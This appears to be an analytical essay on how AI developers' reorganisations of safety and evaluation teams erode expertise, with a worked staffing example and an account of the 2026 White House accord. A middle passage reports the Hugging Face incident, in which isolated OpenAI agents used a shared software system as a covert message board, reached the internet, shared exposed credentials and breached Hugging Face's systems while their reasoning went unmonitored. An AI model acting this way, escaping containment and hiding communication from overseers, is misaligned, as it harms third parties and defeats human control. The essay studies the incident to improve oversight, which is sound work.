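In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, would stay and focus on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which summarised the report.

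OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original article and concluded that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change. Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's reply to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* but left the original article in place, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

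In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, and Scandinaro no longer leads all of it. Neither account describes mass dismissals, and Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people involved still form a team.

That disagreement is partly about the meaning of "team". If the biological and cybersecurity specialists still plan tests together, share tools and review one another's results, removing the overall head may have changed little. If each group now works mainly with a different part of the company, their working relationships have probably weakened, even if everyone is still listed under Jain. An organisation chart would not show which is true, and OpenAI has not said how the staff now work together.

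OpenAI's earlier statements also leave the matter unclear. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already distributed across multiple teams. But Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was advertising for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. The job was to lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Kolter still listed a Preparedness team in May 2026. Either OpenAI had brought the work back together by then, or it uses the word "team" for people who work in different parts of the company.

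The leadership had also been unstable well before the dispute. The first head, Aleksander Mądry, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down about eight months later to work as an "intern" on health-care applications. Tech Digest reported that he later moved to recruiting. Scandinaro arrived about ten months after Quiñonero Candela stepped down and led the team for about six months. Anyone who relied on the head to keep an overview of all the risks would have had to start again several times.

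People below the head of the team may have provided continuity. According to Obsolete, Tejal Patwardhan managed the day-to-day work while Candela was head. Patwardhan had been on the team since its early days, so a change of head did not necessarily interrupt the evaluations. Journalists usually learn when a well-known leader moves, but they hear much less often about moves by the people who maintain the test environments.

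### Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Changes at other companies also involved both reassignment and layoffs. In March 2023 the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other parts of the company, leaving about seven, whom it laid off five months later. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules.

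Microsoft therefore kept the principles and the people who wrote them, but lost a group that knew how to apply them to a particular product. Such knowledge is often tacit, and some of the members who had moved to product teams presumably took it with them. The example also shows that embedding staff in product teams does not guarantee that a smaller central group will last.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members joined the group that built its generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the reassigned staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

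Google DeepMind enlarged its central group instead. Its AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in the previous year and by another 37 per cent so far that year. A team growing at that rate has many newcomers, but its existing members can train them while carrying on with their work.

When Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost their expertise, but it stayed in the industry. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026. Leike and Schulman could not take OpenAI's internal tools or their old colleagues' habits with them. Still, a developer that loses its evaluators may be able to hire experienced replacements from a rival, which Lockheed could not easily do after it laid off aircraft workers.

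### Embedded staff or a central team

The main argument for embedding is that safety staff can act earlier if they work alongside the people who build the models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after the July merger that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quoted a memo in which Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

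Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explained the reasoning. A group that first sees a model at the end of development can find problems, but by then the developers have made many of the decisions that caused them. An embedded specialist might notice during training that a model is learning to cheat, while researchers can still change the tasks. Katz's finding that long-serving teams talked less with other divisions supports the general concern.

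A central safety team can identify dangers that span several specialists' subjects. Constantin objected to the reported break-up of Preparedness because "no single team now holds the whole picture". For example, a cybersecurity evaluator might judge that a model can find software flaws but cannot plan a long attack, while a colleague who studies autonomous agents sees that it can plan very well. Each result might look tolerable until someone considers them together. A central group can also keep a shared set of methods and a record of past mistakes, so that people designing the next cybersecurity test can use a trick discovered in a biology test.

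A separate argument concerns the independence of safety teams. Tom's Guide suggested that a distinct safety team can be a counterweight to people whose job is to make models faster and more capable. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*, a newsletter article, criticised OpenAI's new reporting line on these grounds, because Glaese reports to Chen, the head of research. If a safety evaluator wants to delay a model and a research manager does not, the person who decides is also responsible for the research. However, Stan counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The loss of independence in July may therefore have been smaller than it looked.

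The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July offers some evidence for both positions. During training and testing, AI agents that should have been isolated used a shared system for installing software as a message board, and found ways onto the internet. In late May an internal team noticed an agent doing this. But the leaders who responded when the shared system failed on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had the system rebuilt, which wiped the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The agents had set up another by 8 July.

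Someone close to the models saw the warning early, as advocates of embedding would hope, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. A central group that gathered such observations might have connected them. However, OpenAI already had a central Preparedness team at the time, so having one was not enough. The company has since set clearer rules for when to raise a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. These rules would be useful whether safety staff are embedded or centralised.

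The two arrangements can also be combined: evaluators can spend most of their time with model developers and still belong to a group that shares methods and reviews results. The structure OpenAI described for Preparedness in August, in which specialist leaders all report to one head of safety, could fit this model. That would depend on whether Jain and the specialists have enough time to work across their subjects, and whether Jain can object when research managers want to proceed.

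### Losing expertise and losing authority

A safety group needs expertise to recognise a danger and authority to make the company act on it, and a reorganisation can reduce one without the other. If OpenAI kept every Preparedness specialist but moved release decisions to someone else, its tests could be as good as before but have less influence. A powerful safety committee could still stop a release after losing the people who run the tests, but it might not know which releases to stop.

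Much of the criticism from former OpenAI staff has been about authority. Leike complained about the company's priorities, not about a lack of skilled researchers. Obsolete cites earlier Fortune reporting that the Superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, which would have limited its research however expert its members were. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". On that view, his reassignment did harm even if the rest of the Preparedness team remained just as capable.

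Many dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on AI safety when Fortune (2024) reviewed the departures of May 2024. The magazine asked whether they felt able to press their concerns, which a headcount does not measure.

OpenAI has placed some formal authority outside its research organisation. In September 2024 Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, and chief executive Sam Altman left it. Fortune (2025) reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware later made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

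Such people can object without risking a career at OpenAI, which is an advantage over an embedded evaluator, but they depend on staff to tell them what the tests found. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and briefly did so in 2023, but Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the directors were not confident they were well enough informed to make decisions. Kolter's committee could face the same problem if the specialists who explain the evidence leave.

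Mądry, Lilian Weng and Schulman, who were company insiders on the original committee in May 2024, had left OpenAI or changed jobs by April 2025. OpenAI also set up a Safety Advisory Group of employees, led at first by Agarwal, who left in July 2026. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Planned rotation lets a leader train a successor, and Katz would probably have approved of bringing in new people. But if others leave unexpectedly as well, there may be few people left who remember why the group judged an earlier model as it did.

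### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can look for lost capability in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, the company released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing the safety report that described the tool as a frontier model. Both cases raise fair questions about OpenAI's promises of transparency.

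Missing safety reports are weak evidence of forgetting, though. Evaluators may have done the tests without publishing the results, or managers may have decided that no report was needed. When Obsolete discussed these cases, Google had also not yet published a safety report for its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google DeepMind had been enlarging its safety team. A missing report is therefore not a reliable sign that a developer has disbanded its safety team.

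Testing time is also hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called its practices rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. In a July 2026 memo, Chen confirmed that release cycles had become much shorter, but not how the company divided the time. A group with better software can do more in a week than its predecessors did in a month, but it can still run out of time for the slow work of reading transcripts and checking whether a strange result is real. Listing the hours spent on each kind of work would help outsiders tell whether a group had worked faster or skipped checks.

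Dropped or missed commitments may reveal more, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework overall but pointed out that it dropped OpenAI's promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. These tests require unusual skill in elicitation, so OpenAI might have dropped the promise because it lost the people who could run them. It might also have done so to save time or money, and no public evidence shows which reason applied.

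An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise and who was working on it. This is only one person's experience, but if it was common, OpenAI could miss a commitment because nobody with the relevant expertise knew about it. Repeated changes of team would make this more likely.

The Hugging Face attack raised a more serious question about whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models may have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Whether it acted too late depends on when the models reached that level and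 when its staff could have known.

It is tempting to connect the attack with the reorganisation of the same month. The dates limit what the connection could be.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
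| 10 July | Wired reports the merger of safety with research; agents share Hugging Face credentials that one of them found exposed on the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| End of July | OpenAI changes the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |

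The change to Preparedness came after OpenAI had found the agents, so it cannot have contributed to the attack. The merger is harder to rule out as a minor factor. Axios, citing Wired, described the reorganisation of the alignment teams as messy, and it overlapped with the attack's growth. Managers changing jobs might have been slower to notice a problem. But agents had been exchanging messages for about two months by then, and nobody has published evidence that the merger delayed the response.

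OpenAI's own explanation is more specific. The company was not monitoring the models' reasoning during the tests involved, although a later version of its monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also had weak procedures for passing on early warnings. These failures could occur as easily in a stable organisation as in a disrupted one. The attack might even have caused the later changes, since OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment afterwards.

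OpenAI also showed signs of having kept important skills. In August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the highest level of concern for cybersecurity, and it moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments. So after the reported break-up of Preparedness, staff were still assessing models against the Framework and managers were acting on the results, though this does not show whether the assessments were as good as before.

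None of this public evidence measures whether OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta lost the ability to do something when they reorganised. A better test would have an outside group repeat a sample of a developer's evaluations before and after a change of team, and count the serious faults that the developer's own staff had missed. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, so readers can make a cruder comparison by checking whether reports published after Robinson's departure cover the same dangers, explain unexpected results as fully and give outside testers as much time. If the later reports fall short on any of these, the comparison won't show whether OpenAI has lost the people who could write the missing parts or has decided not to publish them.

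## How capability can be kept through a reorganisation

A manager reorganising a skilled team can try to preserve its knowledge in procedures, in people, in their working relations or in another organisation. No single measure protects against every kind of loss, and the evidence for most measures is weaker than the evidence that the losses occur.

| Measure | Loss it mainly addresses | Main cost |
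|---|---|---|
| Standard procedures and clear authority | Departures | Time to write the procedures and keep them current |
| Moving a team whole | Broken working relations | Disruption for the units around it |
| Refresher exercises | Skill decay | Days away from current projects |
| Overlap and recorded handovers | Departures | Two people in one post for a time |
| A core team | Departures and skill decay | Salaries between busy periods |
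| Outside evaluators | Mass departure | Fees, staff time and the risk of leaks |

### Standard procedures and clear authority

Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies between the 2015 and 2021 financial years. Turnover among IT staff was linked to project delays, but standardised tasks and central authority under a chief information officer reduced those delays. Both helped most when people left by choice and when managers left.

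Hong argues that an agency's structure can hold knowledge about the task. If every project goes through the same stages, a new manager can see which stage her predecessor had reached. If one office approves all changes, she at least knows whom to ask.

The study was observational, so the agencies that standardised their work may also have been better run in other ways. A project can also finish on time and work badly, so the results are little evidence of quality. Still, the study covers many agencies over several years, and it looks at skilled office work, which is closer to an evaluator's job than aircraft assembly is.

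Standard procedures fail when people can't rewrite them as fast as the task changes. METR had to replace or revise many of its tests within ten months. An AI developer would therefore do better to standardise the parts of an evaluation that change slowly, such as how to check that a test environment is sealed, how to record a strange result and who can stop a test. The choice of what to test next has to stay open. Similarly, central authority helps a newcomer only if the person in charge knows the work.

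### Stability before a rare task

Procedures are hardest to maintain for work that seldom arises. Stavick (2023), in *The Long-Term Consequences of State Budget Balancing Decisions*, uses the term "snap back" for agencies that must suddenly perform a task that is both infrequent and different each time. Refuse collectors do the same round every week and can correct their mistakes. A police officer who seldom attends a crime scene can follow a set procedure. A health department facing a new epidemic has neither regular practice nor a set procedure to rely on.

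Stavick tested how staffing affected the COVID-19 vaccination campaign of 2021 by comparing state health departments. The study used payroll records from 45 states to measure how many employees had left each department in the preceding years and how many had served at least eight years. For each additional percentage point of turnover, the share of adults who were fully vaccinated was about half a percentage point lower. The share of long-serving staff also mattered, but less.

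The measure of long service is a rough guide to experience of emergencies, because an employee with exactly eight years' service in 2020 had joined in 2012, after the swine flu pandemic of 2009. The result is therefore better evidence that a department suffers when it has recently lost many people, whoever they were, than that veterans add little.

Vaccination rates also depended on politics and trust in the vaccine. Stavick adjusted for public acceptance and each department's resources, but 45 states are a small sample, and states with high turnover may have differed in ways the records do not show. An article with the same title as Stavick's chapter, *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025), estimates that lowering turnover by one point would cost state health departments about $1.6 billion in extra pay and produce $2.4 billion in benefits from fewer deaths,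 provided that turnover caused the lower uptake.

Agencies can also use the lessons of one emergency to change their institutions before the next. Stavick cites research by Hur and Kim on South Korea, whose disease control agency struggled to diagnose infections quickly during an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015. It then set up new bodies to collect and share information, and put the resulting policies into effect early in 2020. Kirlin doubted that the American authorities could have learned much from earlier outbreaks, because COVID-19 was so much more complex and lethal. Evaluators likewise can't be sure how well the last model's failures predict the next one's.

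Stavick's account of managers applies to reassigned evaluators. A health department gets frequent feedback on its everyday work and very little on its emergency response, so its managers may reasonably organise it around the everyday work. Similarly, the manager of a product team can see every week whether an evaluator has helped to ship a product, but may wait years to learn whether that evaluator can still recognise a dangerous model.

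### Moving a team as a unit

The most direct way to preserve working relationships is to move everyone together. The US Army tried this on a large scale in the 1980s with Project COHORT (Cohesion, Operational Readiness and Training). Soldiers usually joined and left their units one at a time, but COHORT recruits trained together, joined a unit together and stayed in it for three years, including any overseas posting.

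*Unit Manning System* (Vaitkus, 1994) re-analysed surveys of these soldiers from 1983 to 1986. The first survey compared ten COHORT companies in Europe with ordinary companies from the same battalions, which evened out differences in location, type of unit and battalion command. Among junior soldiers, 55 per cent in COHORT companies agreed that people in their company felt very close to each other, compared with 25 per cent in ordinary companies.

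Closer bonds were the only consistent gain for COHORT soldiers, who did not consistently have more confidence in their leaders, training or weapons. They took more pride in their company and were more ready to go to war with it, but only where they rated their leaders, training and weapons at least as highly as soldiers in ordinary companies did. Cohesion also fell over the three years. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which ran the surveys, had earlier reported more favourable results, with COHORT soldiers and units faring better in data from May to December 1985.

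These surveys measured attitudes, so they cannot show whether COHORT companies fought or trained better. Team-building did not reduce errors in the radio experiments, and soldiers who feel close may likewise not know what their comrades are good at. CSBA (2004), a defence think tank, treated cohesion and the tactical skill a unit might gain from training together for longer as separate benefits. An AI developer would be hoping for the gain in skill, and the surveys provide the least evidence about that.

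COHORT did not keep whole teams together either. The Army kept only some of the sergeants and none of the officers in place, so a company could keep its privates for three years while its commanders changed. After 36 months the Army disbanded each company and reassigned its members, which broke all their working relations at once. Replacing a few members each year would have avoided this but made the companies somewhat less cohesive.

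The rest of the Army also had to adapt to the new units. Vaitkus noted that a COHORT company might be out of step with its battalion's training schedule, or strain the battalion's resources because so many people arrived at once. According to *History of Attempts*, an Army summary of its trials, one version failed in Europe because individual tours of duty did not match the units' cycle and local bases could not absorb the soldiers left over. The Army's European command also rejected a version that rotated whole battalions, because of its effect on bases and surrounding communities. A version for Korea was sustainable, though the commands involved had reservations.

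The COHORT companies were a minority in an army that still moved most people individually, and a safety group inside an AI developer would be in a similar position. If a developer moves the group whole, it should move the leader too and check that the new department's deadlines leave time for evaluation. Even then, the move preserves only relationships within the group. An evaluator who used to learn about training problems from an engineer at the next desk may have to find a new source.

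### Refresher exercises

Research on skill decay supports refresher exercises only indirectly, because it shows how much skill people lose without practice but not how much a short exercise would restore. Stavick expects organisations that exist only to handle emergencies to cope better with turnover, because they hold drills between emergencies, as armies hold war games. This argument is theoretical, since Stavick did not compare agencies that drilled with agencies that did not.

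A rough calculation illustrates how much regular practice might help. In the large analysis of procedural skills, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months. If they lose the same proportion each month, they keep 73 per cent of those gains after three months and 28 per cent after a year. Someone who fully regained the skill in an exercise every three months would therefore never fall below 73 per cent. Both assumptions are generous, and the analysis covered skills with a physical component, so the figures illustrate the effect of spacing and do not predict how much skill an evaluator would keep.

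Two days a quarter for each of twelve people comes to 96 working days a year, less than half of one full-time job.

The content of the exercise matters more than its frequency. Arthur and colleagues' review suggested that people may do much worse under conditions that differ from their training. An evaluator should therefore practise on real transcripts, with the usual software and time limits. She might receive twenty old transcripts, some containing cheating that the original reviewers missed, and have to decide which need investigation. The organiser should score accuracy as well as speed, because accuracy fades sooner. The set should also include false alarms, or people will learn to flag everything.

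Someone has to keep collecting new cases for exercises of this kind, because people will recognise the old ones after two or three rounds. The exercises also cover only faults that somebody has already found, so staff can stay good at spotting those and still miss a new one.

### Overlap and recorded handovers

An employer can pay an employee's successor to start before the employee leaves. For *Mitigating the Loss of Institutional Knowledge*, Murray (2025) surveyed contracting staff at the US Office of Naval Research, where Murray also worked. The staff wanted better procedures for departing colleagues, including defined handovers and mentoring, and more informal ways to share what they had learned. The office also had no regular process for checking how it captured and kept important knowledge. Staff thought handovers would help, but the survey did not test whether they do.

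Overlap has a clear advantage over documents, because the successor can ask questions and watch the work. People building TEA lasers succeeded only after contact with someone who had made one work. But a short overlap will probably miss the rare events that call for the most judgement. Suppose a group meets a seriously misleading result twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that it meets at least one during an overlap is about 14 per cent if the overlap lasts four weeks, and still only 39 per cent if it lasts three months.

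The group can use old cases to pass on a departing expert's knowledge. The successor reads the evidence from a past incident and commits to a judgement before the expert explains what happened. If they disagree, the expert has to say which signs she relied on, and may put into words something she would not have thought to include in a manual.

A team can test written procedures in the same way while the people who wrote them are still there. The successor carries out an evaluation from the document alone, and the writer watches without helping. Each time the successor stops or goes wrong, the document has a gap. Rocketdyne's interviews about the F-1 engine had a similar purpose, but a writer who watches the successor can see what a newcomer finds difficult instead of having to guess.

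This method cannot recover anything the experts do not know themselves, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank. Overlap also depends on goodwill and notice. A dismissed employee may leave the same day, and someone who resigns in protest may not want to train a replacement. When several people leave in one month, each successor may need help from a colleague who is also leaving. A developer that plans a reorganisation can avoid some of these problems by recording procedures before it announces the change.

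### A core team with real work

A small permanent core of staff addresses both departures and lack of practice, because its members keep doing the work and can teach others when demand rises. In RAND's models of submarine design, keeping a core worked out better than rebuilding one.

Stavick found that recent turnover mattered more than long service, which suggests that a core also needs to be stable. A few veterans may not be enough if everybody around them is new. A very small core is the hardest to keep stable, because one resignation can remove all its expertise in a subject.

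If three core staff each cover a different subject, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one subject loses its only expert is 27 per cent. With six people, two for each subject, the chance that at least one subject loses both experts is about 3 per cent. Three people can provide almost the same protection if each learns a second subject, so that two people know every subject. Cross-training costs much less than three more salaries, although the second expert in each subject will know it less well.

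The weak point is the assumption that departures are independent. Senior safety staff at OpenAI have left within weeks of one another, and colleagues who object to the same decision may well resign together. Neither doubling the core nor cross-training gives much protection against joint departures.

A core also has to do real evaluations. If its members only maintain documents and advise others, their own skill will fade and they will not encounter the faults that new models produce. Managers may also see that these experts have no urgent deadline and borrow them for other projects, and a core that spends most of its time on other work offers little protection.

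### Outside holders of expertise

Independent evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute keep their expertise when a developer reorganises. They also see models from several developers, so they may recognise a form of cheating that is new to one company because they have seen it in another company's models.

Government testing has expanded in the United States. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release (the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

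Access under such arrangements depends on agreement, which can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might complicate any Commerce Department evaluation agreement with the company. The two were in court over whether the Pentagon could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If a developer has given up its own evaluators, such a dispute could leave nobody with both the skill and the access to test its next model.

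Even outsiders with access see only part of what happened and depend on the developer for much of the background. A group that receives a finished model cannot tell whether an earlier version behaved strangely in training unless the developer records this and passes it on. The early warning before the Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a team inside OpenAI.

Outside evaluators work best with experienced counterparts inside the company, because someone has to know which records to hand over, notice when a tester has misunderstood the set-up and judge whether a surprising result deserves more time. Outside groups also lose staff and reorganise. Such disruption at one small institute could weaken the testing of every model whose developer relies on it.

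### The White House commitments

An agreement between the US government and six AI companies now makes several of these roles part of a voluntary system. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

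- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into technical systems.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls.
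- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversee the repairs.

On 3 December the government and the companies set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

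None of the four layers requires continuity of staff, overlap between leavers and their successors, or a minimum level of experience. A company could replace its entire internal team each year and still meet the commitment, as long as a team existed. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different amounts of expertise.

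The first deadline falls only four weeks after companies agreed to it. A company without a suitable team will struggle to hire and train one in that time, and will probably take people from its existing safety groups. The commitment could then cause a small reorganisation, moving experienced evaluators from testing models to checking controls. The jobs are related, but a person can confirm that a monitor is running without knowing whether it would detect a new kind of danger.

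Auditors could cover part of this gap if the minimum standards required them to. They could find out how many of the people who judged the last model will judge the next one, and which tests no current employee has run. They could also watch staff repeat an old evaluation. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the federal task force on AI, said in October that the government would not "just sit around" and wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force was still considering how the government could independently verify companies' claims.

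### A worked example: twelve evaluators between two releases

Suppose a developer has just released a model and must reorganise its 12-person evaluation group before the next release. It can move the group whole to another department, split it by subject around a shared core, or send all twelve people to different teams. Every number in the following assumptions is invented:

- The group has three specialists each in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, and three generalists who maintain the software and review results in every subject.
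- The next release is 26 weeks away.
- The next evaluation needs 150 person-weeks of work, 100 to replace outdated tests and 50 to run the tests and judge the results.
- In the split, the generalists form the core and work only on evaluation. The specialists give it half their time. Each subject's specialists stay together and meet the core every week, but do not work with the other subjects' specialists.
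- After full dispersal, nobody does any evaluation work until the developer recalls them, and three people resign before then.
- The move itself takes no time, and everyone's weeks are equally productive.

| | Moved whole | Split with a core | Fully dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working pairs kept, out of 66 | 66 | 39 | 0 |
| Person-weeks available for evaluation | 312 | 195 | 0 until recall |
| Margin over the 150 needed | 162 | 45 | Depends on the date of recall |

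Of the 39 pairs that the split keeps, nine are between specialists in the same subject, three are within the core and 27 are between specialists and the core. The 27 pairs it breaks all link specialists in different subjects, who are the people who would have to notice when two results that are tolerable separately are dangerous together. A weekly meeting of all twelve people would maintain these links, though less strongly than daily work.

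The split meets the deadline only if managers protect the specialists' time. With the core intact, the specialists must spend at least 31 per cent of their time on evaluation. If two of the three core members leave at the start, half their time is no longer enough, because the group then has 143 person-weeks for work that needs 150. The other departments would have to give up some of the help they had just gained.

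Full dispersal saves less than it appears to. Nine returning evaluators need almost 17 weeks to do 150 person-weeks of work, so the developer would have to recall them about nine weeks after sending them away. If they are only 80 per cent as productive as before, because they are out of practice and have lost three colleagues, they need almost 21 weeks, and the developer would have to recall them after about five. A developer that waits until the last month will have 36 person-weeks at most, which is enough to run some of the old tests but not to replace many of them.

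Moving the group whole keeps the most capability, and is the better choice if the developer only wants to change who is in charge. It does less for a developer that wants evaluators to influence models during training, which was the main argument for embedding them. Splitting the group helps with that aim and loses a moderate amount of capability, provided that the core exists in practice and more than one person knows each subject. Dispersing the group completely makes sense only if the developer does not expect to need it again, and even outside evaluators would need somebody inside to work with.

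Under any of these plans, the safest time to move people is in the weeks just after a release, because they still remember the old tests well and the next deadline is furthest away. The developer could use that time to record its procedures and begin cross-training before anyone moves.

The company could also measure whether the reorganisation makes the group worse at finding faults. Someone outside the group would first prepare two sets of transcripts and test environments with hidden faults, and try them on other evaluators to check that they are about equally hard. The group would work through one set before the reorganisation and the other three months after it. If the group misses many more faults the second time, that would be a reason to restore some of the old working arrangements while its members are still at the company. With only twelve people and a few dozen faults, a small difference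 could easily be chance.
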